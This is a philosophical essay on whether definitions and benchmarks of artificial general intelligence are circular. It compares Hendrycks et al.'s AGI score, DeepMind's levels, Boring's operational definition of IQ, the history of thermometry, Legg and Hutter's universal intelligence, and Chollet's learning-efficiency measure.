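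"A Definition of AGI" does not define general intelligence circularly, even though it says that a score of 100% "signifies AGI". Its definition specifies tasks rather than a dataset. Testers can use the best tests available at the time, and a high score on a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient for having mastered the task. The paper also warns of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to mask a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may get by if its users give it an entire codebase each time. This warning would make no sense if an ability were nothing more than a score. It would be circular to define AGI as a score of 100% and then cite AGI to explain that score.

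The total score is more open to the objection that it explains nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which is limited by its weakest components. Horsepower helps to explain why a car can climb a hill, but a sum of ten scores cannot explain those scores. The sum doesn't behave like horsepower either. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would get 90%, though Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of averaging lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a total lack of ability in another. With a geometric mean, which biologists use for organisms whose numbers rise and fall sharply, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total to zero, the same as GPT-4's. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings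 could be reasonable. In principle, the choice of weights could put GPT-5 anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Their biggest difficulty is that they have no independent check. The evidence for Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from people, and a test that isolates memory in a person may not isolate it in a machine. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system's success or failure in the workplace would not be straightforward evidence for or against the score. Anyone can grade a system and compare the result with someone else's grades, but this checks only the grading, not whether the ten abilities add up to general intelligence.

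An earlier, more modest framework from Google DeepMind, presented by Morris and colleagues (2023) in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that the framework places leading language models at "Emerging AGI", the first level, and that no public system had reached "Competent AGI". According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Morris and colleagues wanted to provide a "common language" for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and defined AGI by "capabilities rather than processes" because researchers know little about how many AI systems work inside.

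Such a level, used as a label, reports what a system can do, so it is neither circular nor empty. But it is empty to say that a system did well *because* it had reached the Competent level. Morris and colleagues allow that research into the inner workings of models might one day justify including processes in the definition, which would give AI researchers something closer to the moth's wing colour. A system's level also depends on which tasks its evaluators include. Morris and colleagues want tasks that reflect what people value, including things that are hard to quantify. Evaluators could choose tasks on this basis independently of which systems pass, but people with different values would choose differently. The framework leaves out physical tasks, for instance, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that it doesn't explain why.

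Burnell and colleagues, whose framework builds on the levels, go further towards treating scores as fallible measurements. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. Evaluators would test an AI system on tasks kept private, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plot where the system ranks among these adults on each faculty. They note that a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, and that contamination may distort the results. They also make a claim that could be false: a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties is likely to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

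That claim keeps the framework from being circular and gives it a little content, but "some real-world tasks" is so vague that almost any failure would seem to confirm it. Evaluators could fix this by naming the tasks in advance, much as the naturalist used a light meter to predict her moths' fate. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems separately on the work they will be used for, and comparing the two sets of results would provide an independent check.

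OpenAI's 2018 charter, which does not mention tests, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Of the definitions here, this one is closest to defining fitness as survival, because it defines AGI by the outcome that many people want to predict and explain. The definition is not circular, but saying that a system outperforms people at most jobs because it is AGI would explain nothing. Anyone who claims that a high benchmark score shows AGI in this sense can check the claim independently by comparing the system with human workers. The sampling problem returns only when evaluators test the system on a few jobs and generalise to most jobs.

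Defining AGI by an outcome also raises the problem of the camouflaged moth that dies in a forest fire, because a capable system can fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities. A highly capable system that the law barred from most jobs would not outperform anyone at them, though it might be able to. Something can also succeed for reasons other than general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a different economic standard, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

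These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones applied several types of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a psychometric profile, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. An economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. One person did all the scoring, so others might judge some cases differently, but it is hard to dispute that the definitions disagree.

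If the scores all measure general intelligence, the verdicts contradict one another and some must be wrong. Aguilera Briones thinks three of the best-known approaches are "not three estimates of one quantity" but measures of three different quantities. In that case the verdicts don't conflict, but a low score on one benchmark is no evidence against a high score on another, so the researcher was entitled to ignore A's 40 on the new benchmark.

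## Is it a mistake to say that intelligence is whatever the tests measure?

If every benchmark measures a different quantity, researchers might as well let each test define what it measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed something like this in 1923, when he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He had reasons for this definition and meant it to be provisional, though psychology students usually learn that it was silly.

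### Boring's starting point

The year before, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* against thinking of an intelligence test as a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales. *The New Republic* published both that article and Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, which begins with what testers had observed. People's scores differ widely, but someone who takes a test again cannot change her score much, and a second test puts the same people in roughly the same order. These results were not guaranteed, so the tests evidently measure something fairly stable. Boring proposed to call it intelligence and to mean nothing more by the word "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He admitted that the everyday meaning is much broader, and wished that psychologists had chosen a technical term instead.

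Boring expected psychologists to extend the definition by measuring some other capacity in the same people and seeing how closely it followed their test scores. If the correlation was 60 percent, he would say that the capacity was 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent some special ability. A statistician today would square the correlation and say that the two share 36 percent of their variation. The best argument for an operational definition is that it lets researchers who disagree about the nature of intelligence study the same thing and find out what else it is connected with. Boring was recommending the definition, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list him among those who accuse intelligence testing of circularity.

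Later in the article, Boring drew conclusions that his definition could not support. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. Critics had complained that the tests were unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. Boring replied that such people have less power and so must "go up the hill on low gear". But if intelligence is only what the tests test, having little of it just means scoring low, which cannot explain why someone is slow at the test. He also inferred that competent army surgeons with low scores must have become competent relatively late. Anyone could have checked this claim by looking up when the surgeons qualified, but it does not follow from his definition, and he cited no records.

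### Intelligence as an index

Ninety years later, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) defended Boring's formula on new grounds in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. Many psychologists explain the correlations between mental tests by a single underlying ability, the general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues consider a different explanation, in which abilities such as memory and language help one another to develop. For instance, a child with a good memory learns words faster, and knowing more words makes other things easier to remember. Test scores would then be correlated even without a single ability underlying them all.

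In that case, an IQ score is an index, like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises the share prices of thirty large American companies but does not cause the economy to grow. There would be no hidden quantity for an IQ test to get right or wrong, so testers would choose its parts for practical reasons, such as how well the total predicts success at school or work. Van der Maas and colleagues say that the index might even include the number of books a person owns. All this depends on their model, because if a single ability does underlie the scores, a test can measure it well or badly, and Boring's formula is wrong.

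On a deflationary view, "intelligence" is only an abbreviation for a set of scores. Someone who holds this view avoids circular explanations because she doesn't use intelligence to explain anything, but she also loses a basis for forecasts. Suppose model A averages 80 across twenty benchmarks and model B averages 70. She can call A more intelligent, but she can't conclude from this that A will be better at checking contracts, a task nobody has tried with either model.

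Van der Maas and colleagues do want to make forecasts, and an index can support them if it has a track record. If forty earlier models had checked contracts, and those with higher averages had made fewer mistakes, she would have some reason to favor A. The forecast would rest on those forty models and A's similarity to them, and calling A "intelligent" would add nothing. If the task is new, or A works very differently from its predecessors, she has no basis for a forecast, though these are often the cases in which people most want one.

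Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that researchers who start with a deflationary view of AGI don't keep to it, and they discuss two examples, the "levels of AGI" from Google DeepMind and a 2012 framework by Adams and colleagues. Each was meant to provide a common language but ended up including judgements about what is worth building or measuring. The DeepMind researchers, for example, objected to a test in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because pursuing it might make AI more dangerous.

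These examples don't show that researchers with a deflationary view go back to explaining scores by intelligence. They cover only two frameworks, and making a value judgement doesn't commit a researcher to an explanation. An editor could choose the companies in a share index for political reasons and still use the index only as a summary.

The history of IQ testing is better evidence of that. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, the philosopher Gökhan Akbay gives the example of John Carroll, whose work helped to found Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. When accused of treating statistical abstractions as real things, Carroll answered that his factors were not hypothetical entities. Yet he also wrote that success in business administration depends on an "underlying ability", not on knowledge of particular test items. Like Boring when he talked of power, Carroll meant more than a shorthand for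 test results.

### When the procedure is the concept

The physicist Percy Bridgman set out operationalism, the general theory of operational definitions, in 1927. He had created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, at which all the existing gauges broke down, so he had to work out what "pressure" meant there. As Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman was also shaken by Einstein's discovery that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to judge it. He concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length measured with a ruler and distance measured by timing light are strictly two different concepts. Physicists may use one word for both if the results agree wherever both methods work, but Bridgman thought this was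 only a practical convenience.

His ideas caught on more with psychologists than with physicists, as *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* notes. Within a year they met an objection that Green, in *Operationism again*, traces to L. J. Russell in 1928 and still considers decisive. If a concept is nothing but a procedure, every new procedure creates a new concept. Replacing one question in a hundred-question benchmark would then create a new kind of intelligence, and scores on the old version would measure something else. The philosopher Carl Hempel later complained that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is to find a simple account that connects them. Definitions of AGI that give different verdicts may well concern different quantities, as Aguilera Briones believes, but a difference in their tests doesn't prove it.

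Another objection, which Chang credits to Donald Gillies, is that a test that defines a concept could never measure it wrongly. IQ scores have risen by 5 to 25 points a generation, according to figures in Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Many researchers doubt that intelligence has risen that much, but if intelligence is whatever the tests measure, it must have risen exactly as much as the scores. Likewise, a developer who raised a model's score by training it on leaked test questions would be making it more intelligent, and nobody could call the result contaminated.

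Both objections refute the strict doctrine, but Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "going too far" when taken out of context. By the 1950s, operationist psychologists were using such definitions provisionally, to specify what researchers would count as evidence of a property. Boring had originally proposed something similar.

Chen uses four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to assess how well Boring's definition works for AI. By Carnap's criteria, a scientific definition should stay reasonably close to the everyday concept, be exact, lead to further discoveries, and be simple. Chen finds that the IQ definition has led to many discoveries about people but fits the everyday concept less well, since it leaves out animals, infants and anyone who cannot take the test.

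Applying the definition to machines creates further problems. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is unclear how much a machine would improve by going from 50 to 55. A separate IQ test for AI might help, but then "IQ" would mean two things. Developers can also train a system on each part of the test separately, and some researchers have built systems specifically to solve IQ problems. In people, high scores tend to go with other achievements, which is why psychologists found the definition useful. Nobody can assume the same of machines, and this seems to be Chen's best reason for rejecting the definition as a universal one.

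### How thermometers improved

Physicists once had much the same trouble with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley complaining in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". It helped to set every thermometer to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. But thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed in between, as these figures from Chang's book, given in the NYU notes, show:

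| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter needs to know the temperature, and for that she needs a thermometer she can trust. A strict operationalist would avoid the problem by saying there are three kinds of temperature.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested each type of thermometer by varying a detail of its construction and checking whether the readings still agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities. An oil bath cannot have two temperatures at once, so a type of thermometer that gives it two cannot be right, whatever temperature turns out to be. Mapping Ignorance's *How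 scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that the agreement among air thermometers was not final proof that they were right, because Regnault could always have varied something else. He also had not shown that air expands evenly.

But physicists now had a better instrument for experiments. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the theory of heat instead of by any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to calculate small corrections to the air thermometer. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it.

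An instrument could also turn out to be badly wrong. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil the mercury in a thermometer and melt its glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, assumed the shrinkage was proportional to temperature, and used the expansion of silver to convert his scale into degrees Fahrenheit. This gave 21,877°F for one of his furnaces, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

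The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to Wedgwood's figures without having a reliable thermometer for high temperatures himself. The figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but every chemist who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after turning bright red, with little extra fuel. According to a passage from Chang in the NYU notes, other ways of measuring high temperatures were no better established than Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

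Daniell could object only because "temperature" already meant more than a reading on Wedgwood's scale. People knew that fire makes things hotter, that hot things cool when left in the air, and roughly how much fuel it takes to melt a metal. Boring's formula is a mistake if it excludes such knowledge, but it is no worse than the early thermometers as a first step that later observations can correct.

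### Did intelligence tests improve in the same way?

Akbay thinks they did not. He calls it "bootstrapping" when scientists start with a poor measure and a poor theory and use each to improve the other. He thinks this is inevitable in a young science and that it went well with thermometers. But he argues that intelligence testing was "degenerate bootstrapping", because testers kept checking their tests against other tests, or against things much like them.

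In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test to identify Parisian schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Binet wanted something more objective than teachers' opinions, yet he used those opinions to correct the test. Lewis Terman adapted it for the United States in 1916, and he and Maud Merrill judged their 1937 revision by how well it agreed with the 1916 version. They also chose questions that made the scores follow a bell curve, and removed those that seemed unfair to one sex. So the bell curve and the similar averages for men and women resulted from how the questions were chosen, and were not discoveries about intelligence.

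Terman knew that he needed a scale with equal units to find out whether intelligence follows a bell curve, and that he could make one only by assuming the bell curve. He compared this to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". David Wechsler, who created the main rival to Terman's test, asked how progress at school could validate a test that was supposed to improve on the school's judgement. According to Akbay, Wechsler then relied on the same kind of evidence himself.

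The contrast between intelligence tests and thermometers is only partly fair. Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds circularity both in the history of temperature and in measures of quality of life, so circularity cannot be what distinguishes the two. Regnault compared thermometers with other thermometers. Boring's observation that different tests rank people in much the same order resembles Regnault's check and could have failed, but it is weaker. Regnault varied things that should make no difference, such as the glass, whereas two intelligence tests may agree simply because they ask similar questions.

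Akbay also underrates the corrections that testers made. Wechsler thought Terman's test relied too much on language and could wrongly class people as mentally deficient if English was not their first language. Like Daniell, he was judging the instrument by something other than its own readings. Some outside checks, such as exams, resemble tests, but most jobs don't. Akbay himself mentions a correlation of about 0.2 between test scores and job performance, which is weak evidence but doesn't come from another test.

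His argument about theory is stronger. Kelvin's work allowed physicists to calculate an air thermometer's error. Psychologists have no comparable account of what happens when someone solves a test question, so they cannot calculate the error in a score. Akbay sees some hope in brain research, if researchers stop judging it against IQ. In a 1988 study, people who scored higher on a reasoning test showed less brain activity while taking it, which suggested that intelligent brains are more efficient. But a 2013 study found that on harder tasks, people with high IQs showed more activity in the brain networks that the task required. Without a theory, it is hard to tell whether the IQ test, the brain measurements or the idea of efficiency is wrong. Still, Kelvin proposed his first absolute scale more than two centuries after the first thermometers, and intelligence tests are only about 120 years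 old.

AI researchers are in some ways closer to Halley's workmen. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that they often rely on ad hoc benchmarks without a coherent theory. But they can easily run checks like Regnault's by shuffling a benchmark's answer options or, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, rewording its questions. If a model's score changes a lot, the benchmark is a flawed measure of general intelligence, however we define it.

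They can also use rough knowledge, as Daniell did. Deleting a random half of a model's connections should not make it more intelligent, so we should distrust any benchmark on which the damaged model scores higher. A benchmark could pass both checks and still measure only a narrow skill, as Regnault's air thermometers could have agreed with one another and all been wrong.

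## Can general intelligence be defined without naming particular tests?

Any benchmark may leave out the tasks that matter. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this problem in *Universal Intelligence* by including every task that a computer could set. They condensed some 70 existing definitions into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and turned that statement into a formula.

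### Every task at once

An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. Its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent is doing well. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar each time it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this framework.

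An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine". Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

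The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the expected answer to "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter's weighting likewise rewards agents that prefer the simplest rule that fits.

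Suppose that only three environments existed (real ones would take many more bits to describe), and that we wanted to compare an agent that learns a little of everything with a program that can only play chess:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing one button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
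| Play chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1 |

The generalist's universal intelligence is 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.33. The chess program's is 1/64, or about 0.02. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

### A propensity to earn rewards

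Universal intelligence is a propensity, like fitness in Brandon's formula, with expected rewards in place of expected offspring. An agent's Υ therefore depends on what it would do in environments it may never encounter, and one lucky result does not raise it.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the role of luck with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Players who answer "Yes" get the note. Any intelligent player will have learned to answer "Yes" by the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might answer "No" and live. Surviving doesn't make her more intelligent, just as being missed by the lightning didn't make one twin fitter than the other.

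The definition is not circular, since it specifies rewards and complexity without mentioning intelligence. It does make some statements true by definition, such as that more intelligent agents earn more reward on the weighted average. Another is that no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. But Legg and Hutter derived Υ from the equations for AIXI, so AIXI's maximal Υ is not independent evidence that it is intelligent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that maximising Υ amounts to being optimal in AIXI's sense, and calls the result "not surprising" for much the same reason.

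Brandon's formula gives an organism's fitness in one particular environment, which biologists can observe. Υ covers all environments, so no single complicated one affects it much. If the shortest description of our world took 1,000 bits, our world's weight would be about 1 in 10^301, and an agent could fail at everything here without noticeably lowering its Υ. Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high Υ to do reasonably well in many complex environments too. They may be right, but the agent would still start with no knowledge of Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that "you would not want to be a passenger" in a car driven by AIXI, although a system built for driving would do worse than AIXI at unrelated tasks.

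### Choosing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess environment takes many instructions in most programming languages, but only one in a language with a built-in command for chess. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching reference machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of that program. But each bit of change doubles or halves the environment's weight, so a 100-bit translation program could change the weight by a factor of about 10^30.

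In the example above, suppose we switch to a machine on which chess takes 1 bit and the button games take 5 and 6. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and the button games have weights of 1/32 and 1/64. Although neither agent has changed, the generalist's universal intelligence drops from 0.33 to 0.09, and the chess program's rises from 0.02 to 0.5.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but expected it to matter little among simple, natural machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent that follows a computable rule, however foolish, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured with a different machine from the one it uses to weigh its own hypotheses.

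Suppose an agent always presses the left button. We can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to a world where an agent that presses anything else gets no reward from then on. Until that happens, the world gives rewards much as a mixture of all the others would. The left-presser never triggers the penalty, but a more curious agent soon does and ends up in what Leike and Hutter call "hell", where nothing it learns can help. They conclude that this measure of intelligence, which Hutter helped devise, is "entirely subjective".

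The researcher who could pick whichever six questions favoured model B had the same freedom on a smaller scale. Both choices need a reason other than which agents do well. One possible reason is simplicity, but Legg and Hutter admit that nobody has found an elegant way to identify the simplest machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention another option, which is to choose a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by how likely an agent is to meet it. This would justify the weights independently of which agents do well, but someone would first have to find out which challenges the world presents and how often. Benchmark designers already face that problem.

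### Back to a sample of tasks

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. We cannot always rule out a shorter one than the best we have found, because we have no general way to tell whether a candidate program will ever finish running.

Legg and Hutter answer that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, although testers can check for only some regularities. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and we would have to call it random. Legg and Hutter say that when a test fails in this way, we should improve the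 test and keep the definition. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by a fixed benchmark, since a developer could likewise build a model that passes the benchmark without being intelligent.

Legg and Veness built such a test. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. An agent's score was its average reward. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond and ran each remaining program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

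Legg and Veness drew their tasks at random from a population they had specified, so standard margins of error apply to their scores. But these margins cover only performance on random BF programs that respond quickly enough, and hardly anyone wants an agent for that. Running more programs would reduce the role of luck, but it would not show whether the agent can check a contract. There is again a gap between potential and measured performance, as there was when biologists measured fitness by counting offspring.

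### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that measuring performance was the wrong approach. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treats a skill as only the product of that process. In people, skill and intelligence usually go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help her learn other things. A machine may have acquired its skill in some other way.

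Chollet points out that developers can raise a machine's skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. He describes a program that stores situations with good responses to them, and responds to each new situation by looking up the most similar one in its memory. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

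Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction between a score and the rate at which it improves. Suppose two systems both score 80 today. If one scored 80 a year ago and the other scored 20, only the second has shown any ability to learn, but today's scores don't show this. Wang suggests that scores are a better guide to learning ability in people because we start from roughly similar levels.

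Chollet's own formula is long, but he summarises what each task contributes to a system's intelligence as:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, also measured as a share of the solution. It can exceed 1 because a slow learner needs the same information several times. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the solution that one could not get from the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet weights each task's contribution by the value we place on the task, and averages over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope.

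For example, suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both begin with priors of 0.1. The fast learner needs experience of 0.4, so its result is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner needs 1.9, so its result is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25. The fast learner is therefore four times as intelligent as the slow one, at least on this task. A system that could do the task before training would face a generalisation difficulty near zero, so its result would be close to zero however well it performed.

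### What remains a matter of choice

Chollet does not think intelligence can be general in an absolute sense, and he explains why by comparing it with athletic fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming, sit-ups and throwing basketballs, he expects the results would all be correlated, and we could sensibly call some people fitter than others. But even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies can do far more than run across the savanna where they evolved, but they could not survive in most of the universe.

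Chollet argues that human minds are just as specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all agents on one universal scale. He thinks a measure of intelligence has to start from a particular scope of tasks, and that the only scope we can meaningfully assess for now is the range of tasks relevant to humans.

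That choice is a convention, as Chollet admits when he calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". The values assigned to tasks and the level of skill that counts as enough are conventions too. Chollet must also decide what prior knowledge the tests may assume. To compare people and machines fairly, he wants tests that presuppose only what humans know innately. He takes this to be some basic knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry, but acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the list. His formula measures information by the length of the shortest program, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on a reference machine and nobody can calculate it exactly.

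In practice, Chollet also relied on a sample of tasks. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The test-taker sees about three examples of each rule and must apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept some of the puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. The score is only the percentage of puzzles solved. It doesn't measure priors or experience, which Chollet tried to control through the design of the puzzles. Wang, who largely agrees with Chollet's definition, objects that ARC is entirely visual. He accepts that any practical test must use specific problems and that the selection will bias the results, so he would treat each test as one piece of evidence among many.

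Someone could still use Chollet's definition to give an empty explanation. If "more intelligent" means "learns more from less", then saying that a system learned chess from a few games because it is more intelligent explains nothing. But the definition does help explain scores. When two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same training, and one ends up with a higher score, the difference in how efficiently they learn explains the difference in skill. We can also test this explanation on other tasks. A system that has learned ten unrelated tasks quickly should learn an eleventh quickly, but that prediction could turn out to be false.

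### Does the method matter?

The psychologist Herbert Roitblat thinks that neither scores nor learning curves are enough, because general intelligence concerns *how* a system gets its answers. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he accuses people who rely on benchmarks of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They reason that a system with general intelligence would pass the test, that this system passed, and that it therefore has general intelligence. This is like concluding from an empty cookie jar alone that a particular child emptied it.

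One of his examples is a test of common sense. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the reader has to work out who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. The test's designers hoped that only a system with common sense could answer both versions correctly. But a system might succeed because "feared" appears more often near "councilmen" in its training text, and "advocated" more often near "demonstrators".

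Roitblat also describes a way to pass ARC without reasoning. People would label every pattern that the puzzles might use with the rule it illustrates, and the model would just report their labels. Taken literally, this is impossible, since even a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours has 10^100 possible versions. But developers might label kinds of pattern instead of individual grids, and then they would be doing much of the abstract thinking themselves.

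Roitblat is right that the inference is not logically valid. But scientists regularly infer causes from effects, and the strength of the inference depends on how likely the rival causes were to produce the same effect. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a system uses a general method. A general method would pass the test 90% of the time, and a narrow trick would pass 30% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the system's method is general to 25%. If we redesign the test so that narrow tricks pass only 3% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 77%. Roitblat's objection is therefore a reason to look for tests that narrow methods are likely to fail, and he calls for experiments to find out whether a competence is general.

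A deeper reply is that we recognise mechanisms by what they achieve. Even if engineers could trace every step inside a model, they would need a reason to call one pattern of activity "general reasoning" and another "word association". The obvious reason would be that the first leads to correct answers on many kinds of problem, while the second fails when the wording changes. If so, we still have to judge systems by their performance even when we can look inside them.

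*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) offers a criterion that combines the two. A system memorises if it has to get bigger to give more correct answers, and it knows a subject if it can give ever more of them while staying the same size. For example, a multiplication table grows from 100 entries for numbers up to 10 to 10,000 entries for numbers up to 100, while the rules for long multiplication take up the same space however large the numbers are.

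Success on a test can sometimes reveal the method a system used. There are about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far more than any computer could store, so a system that correctly multiplies pairs chosen at random must be calculating the products rather than looking them up. The same reasoning applies to the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a table. Choi calculates that even for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would need 10^400 entries, whereas the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Legg and Hutter say that they would not care how such a machine worked as long as it performed well across a wide range of environments.

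The criterion rules out memorisation but doesn't establish that an ability is general. A pocket calculator passes it for multiplication. Roitblat uses calculators to argue that generality depends on how many *types* of problem a system can solve, not how many problems. He also argues that researchers need a theory of general intelligence, and admits he doesn't have one.

Judging a mechanism by its achievements would be circular only if we used the same achievements to identify the mechanism and to show that it works. If researchers found a mechanism that many successful models shared and weaker ones lacked, they could look for it in a new model before giving that model any tests, just as the naturalist used her light meter before counting survivors.

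### Starting from an achievement

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's both treat intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's performance also depends on its hardware and the world it acts in. A chess program that would win on a fast computer may run out of time on a slow one. Bennett would rather judge the whole system by how well it adapts, and counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some others.

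This comparison needs no weights, so nobody can reverse it by choosing a different reference machine. But it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. If one system can translate Greek but not drive, and another can drive but not translate Greek, neither counts as more adaptable. Nobody can try every task, so a claim that one system can do everything another can will again depend on a sample of tasks.

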